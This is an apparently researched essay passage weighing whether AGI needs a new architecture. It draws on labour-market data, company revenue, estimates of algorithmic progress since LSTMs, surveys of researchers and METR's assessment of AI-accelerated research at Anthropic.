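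Freelance markets show a modest effect from language models. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA tracked 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026, in a working paper described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting which freelancers would be hired, while hourly rates became more useful. Clients may be treating freelancers as more interchangeable now that a model can do some of the work.

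AI has also added some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, although both companies benefit from that conclusion. Falling demand for some tasks and rising demand for others is what we'd expect if AI automates parts of jobs and people do the rest. But the same pattern could appear early in the spread of a system that will eventually do everything.

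### Revenue and profits

AI companies' revenue is the most direct evidence that customers value current systems. According to unaudited figures Amodei gave Patel, Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, then rose by another few billion in January 2026.

If they are roughly right, models that can't keep learning from each customer's work can still earn about $10 billion a year. Reaching trillions would require the growth to continue, and Amodei himself said that the tenfold annual increases can't go on forever. He also thought it could take one or two years, or possibly as many as five, to earn trillions after building a "country of geniuses", so a period of low revenue would not prove that the technology had failed. $10 billion is only 0.02% of the wages that Patel mentioned, so it is weak evidence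 of how much work these systems could eventually do.

Revenue also doesn't show how much customers gain from what they buy. Amodei said many large companies found Claude Code so productive that they took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. That suggests they expected to benefit, but he was describing his own company's product.

The customers' profits could be misleading too. If every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs and then lowers its prices, the public gains but profits may not change. If profits stayed flat because AI wasn't helping much, Patel could say the systems lack something important, while Amodei could say large companies need more time to reorganise.

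A better test of what the systems lack would follow companies that use the same model for the same kind of work, only some of which have written down what a new employee needs to know. If those companies gained much more from the model, missing context would be holding the others back. Researchers could then give the other companies' agents better notes, or train them on past work, and see how much of the difference disappeared before concluding that the agents needed a new architecture.

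## Where past gains came from, and what researchers expect

We can estimate how much a new architecture might matter by looking at how much the last one did. Language modelling has had one major change of architecture since 2012. Around 2018, developers began to switch from recurrent networks, mostly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), to transformers. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Researchers have tried to separate the effect of this switch from those of smaller improvements and greater computing power.

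### Eleven years of progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for their prediction error L:

L = A·e^(−a(Y − Y₀))/N^α + B·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. In the formula without the exponential factors, error falls as models and datasets grow. With them, error can also fall over time when N and D stay the same, and Ho and colleagues treat that part of the fall as algorithmic progress.

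Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more computation. The computation developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, and this growth explains 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance. By adding a term that applied only to transformers, they estimated that a transformer needed about 7.2 times less computation than the alternatives, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the algorithmic gain, or nearly two years of progress.

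Other researchers have published similar halving times, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against taking this as confirmation. It argues that some of the estimates are for the cost of training a model and another is for the cost of running one.

### Why the transformer's advantage grew

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes by training LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without several improvements made since 2017, all at a range of small sizes. Both kinds of transformer improved at nearly the same rate as computation increased, so the later changes gave roughly the same advantage at every size. The LSTMs improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage over them grew with scale.

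A small difference in how fast error falls with computation can have a large effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−0.08) for an LSTM and as C^(−0.10) for a transformer, where C is the amount of computation. Each time the transformer's computation grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.10/0.08), or about 18, to achieve the same reduction in error. After six such increases, the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's has grown by a factor of about 32.

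Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold advantage at a high error threshold and a 29-fold advantage at a lower one, which takes more computation to reach. They then extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Grade | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | Redesign | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | Retraining | 3.7 times | 16% |
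| Other changes included in the estimate | Mixed | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | | 3,360 times | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares come from their logarithms.)

The transformer's share is much higher than the one-fifth that Ho and colleagues found, partly because the transformer's advantage hardly changes with scale in their formula. The higher estimate depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But when they change the difference between the two rates by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the rebalancing together still account for most of the gain.

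The result supports both sides of the dispute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures, because most small refinements contributed little. But a single redesign kept producing gains for years as developers added computation, as people who expect scaling to continue would predict. One example cannot show how often such changes happen or whether another is available.

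The experiments measure efficiency, so they don't show that an LSTM could never learn what a transformer can. If the efficiency gap keeps growing, though, the extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer will eventually become impractical. The transformer could therefore count as an architectural breakthrough for abilities that appear only at very large scale, even though its advantage at first was only that it needed less compute. Counting arithmetic operations also leaves out the parallel processing that made such large training runs practical.

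Within the transformer era, better data seems to have contributed more than better training recipes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest training budget, better data helped as much as using 12 times more computation, and better recipes, including changes to the network, helped as much as using 3.7 times more. The models were small and the tests fairly easy. Patel and Han also think efficiency understates what changes to the network achieved, because many of those changes let developers use more computation without training becoming unstable or running out of memory.

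### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

The next large step, reasoning models, came from a new way of training. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

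The Chinese company DeepSeek provides the cleanest comparison because it published how it built its models. It released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 less than four weeks later. Both have the same architecture and started from the same pre-trained weights, but V3 scored 133 and R1 scored 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger pre-training run and did not reason before answering, scored 138 in February 2025. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o1 had scored 143 ten weeks earlier.

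The timing is less exact than these comparisons suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that growth in the index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Other improvements may have contributed, or the estimated date may be a few months off. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October 2024, which is closer to that model's release.

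Reasoning also costs more to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models helped as much as using about ten times more pre-training computation, but made answers much longer. A gain of that size without a redesign is good evidence that progress can accelerate while the architecture stays the same, though it doesn't show that new training methods can supply every missing ability.

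### Redesigns already in use

The transformer has also been changing. In a mixture of experts, each feed-forward layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i for the vector x, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, the layer passes on

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, released in February 2026, has 397 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. It can therefore store far more than a model with 17 billion weights while doing about as much arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from other studies that mixtures of experts halve the training computation needed.

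Linear attention reduces the cost of long texts by replacing the growing KV cache with a single matrix S. In its simplest form, it adds each key k and value v to S and reads from S with the query q:

S ← S + vkᵀ

output = Sq

With vectors of 128 numbers, S holds 16,384 numbers whether the model has read ten tokens or ten million. But entries blur together, so the model recalls exact details less reliably. Hybrid models therefore keep some layers of ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have three linear layers for each ordinary one, and Qwen 3.5 uses a similar design. For the imagined worker with 500 days of history, replacing three quarters of the layers with linear ones would cut the cache from 4.9 TB to about 1.2 TB.

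These hybrids also correct S as they read. Before storing a value, they check what S already returns for that key and store only the difference. This closely resembles the surprise rule in Titans, so released models already have a simple form of memory that learns during use. But the contents of S are lost when the session ends unless the software saves them.

Neither redesign is known to have given a model an ability that an ordinary transformer couldn't acquire with more resources, so neither counts as an architectural breakthrough in the strict sense. Scores didn't jump either. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 147 on Epoch's index, nine points below OpenAI's best model of the same month, although the two companies may have used very different amounts of computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their networks, so the leading models may contain larger changes than these.

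### What researchers expect

The best-known survey on this question is in *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The survey had 475 participants. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies.

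The question covers all current approaches, though news reports often present the result as a verdict on language models. It also doesn't distinguish a new architecture from a new training method, so someone who expected reinforcement learning to supply the missing abilities could have answered "unlikely" because that involves more than scaling. The answers predate most of the results of 2025 and 2026. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the accompanying panel of 24 researchers named continual learning, long-term planning and episodic memory (the memory of particular events) as weaknesses of current architectures. Planning has since improved a great deal, at least on the software tasks that METR uses.

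An older survey is a reason for caution about such predictions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is an online copy of a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence and let people choose several. Only 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the approach that went on to dominate the field. More people (47.9%) chose cognitive science, and about a third chose methods that nobody yet knew of.

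Leaders of AI companies have more recent information but also products to sell. At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said AGI was possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads work on Google's Gemini models, was more reserved. He said he would probably have called today's models AGI seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. In the reported remarks, neither said whether the remaining work needs a new architecture. Sutskever also left that open when he called for a return to research in November 2025.

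In an interview described by Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the debate about how far text models can go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the next big breakthrough would be "infinite, perfect memory". In a 2026 talk, he bet that researchers could still find a new architecture that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs.

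In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus treats the talk as an admission and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman says only that a better architecture exists, not whether AGI needs one. The comparison with LSTMs suggests a large gain in efficiency that grows with scale. Altman could expect that gain and still agree with Brockman that transformers will reach AGI. He sounded no less confident on 1 December 2026, when he told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports.

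Investors are also funding alternatives. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to build world models, from backers including Cathay Innovation and Bezos Expeditions, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. The company says it also wants its systems to have persistent memory. OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure by October 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's covers years of future spending and much of that hardware will run products. We also can't infer from these figures how likely investors think AMI Labs is to succeed, since even a small chance of replacing the dominant technology could justify the investment.

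If a new architecture's advantage grows with computation, as the transformer's did, a small company might build something better and see only a modest improvement in its tests. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale but better at large scale. Weak results from small versions of JEPA, Titans or HOPE therefore don't rule those designs out, but good results don't prove that they will scale.

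### Whether AI could find the missing architecture

Even if AGI needs a new architecture, current models might still lead to AGI if they can do AI research well enough to discover that architecture. OpenAI has planned to have an AI system that can run research projects on its own by March 2028. Some sceptics deny that this can work. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the sceptics' position, in which models built on current architectures can't reach AGI or invent the architectures that would.

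The most detailed evidence on automated research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Training computation hadn't grown any faster, so that couldn't explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but considered that number very uncertain.

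Anthropic staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had so far made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, questions and framing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and summarised one as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

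Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks and had changed that view several times during the investigation. Zvi Mowshowitz is much less cautious in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

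Doubling the pace of research doesn't show that AI can invent an architecture, because the improvements at Anthropic may consist of better data, better training tasks and faster engineering. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Automated researchers could test new architectures the same way, as long as the advantage appears in small experiments. The transformer would have passed such a test, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it was several times more efficient than an LSTM even at small sizes. A design whose advantage appears only at very large scale would take expensive training runs to identify, however many automated researchers were proposing ideas.

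Patel has a more basic objection. In his December 2025 essay, he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child could discover the algorithm for AGI, which people have sought for the better part of a century. He also argues that if the companies were about to automate research, they would have little reason to spend money on environments that train models in office skills, since a model doesn't need to make good PowerPoint slides to do Sutskever's job. But the companies also need revenue in the meantime, and customers will pay for models that can make slides.

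*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) provides evidence for Patel's premise. It introduced a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, to test whether they learn from their mistakes. Epoch found little evidence that they do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related risk, that models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Such a model might keep refining existing architectures without ever finding a different kind.

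Patel's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, though, because a system can help build an ability it lacks. Engineers who can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads have built machines that can. An automated researcher could try thousands of learning rules and keep the ones that score well, without learning much itself from one experiment to the next. This requires a reliable score. Prediction error is easy to measure, but researchers have only begun to develop good tests of how well a system learns over months of work. Models have designed evaluations for METR, which judged none of them useful. For now, people would probably have to define the search's goal.

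Patel also doubts that anyone will solve continual learning in one step. He expected companies to release early versions in 2026, with human-level learning taking another five to ten years. If he is right, AI could speed up research by running experiments for people who still choose the direction, long before it could do all of the research itself.
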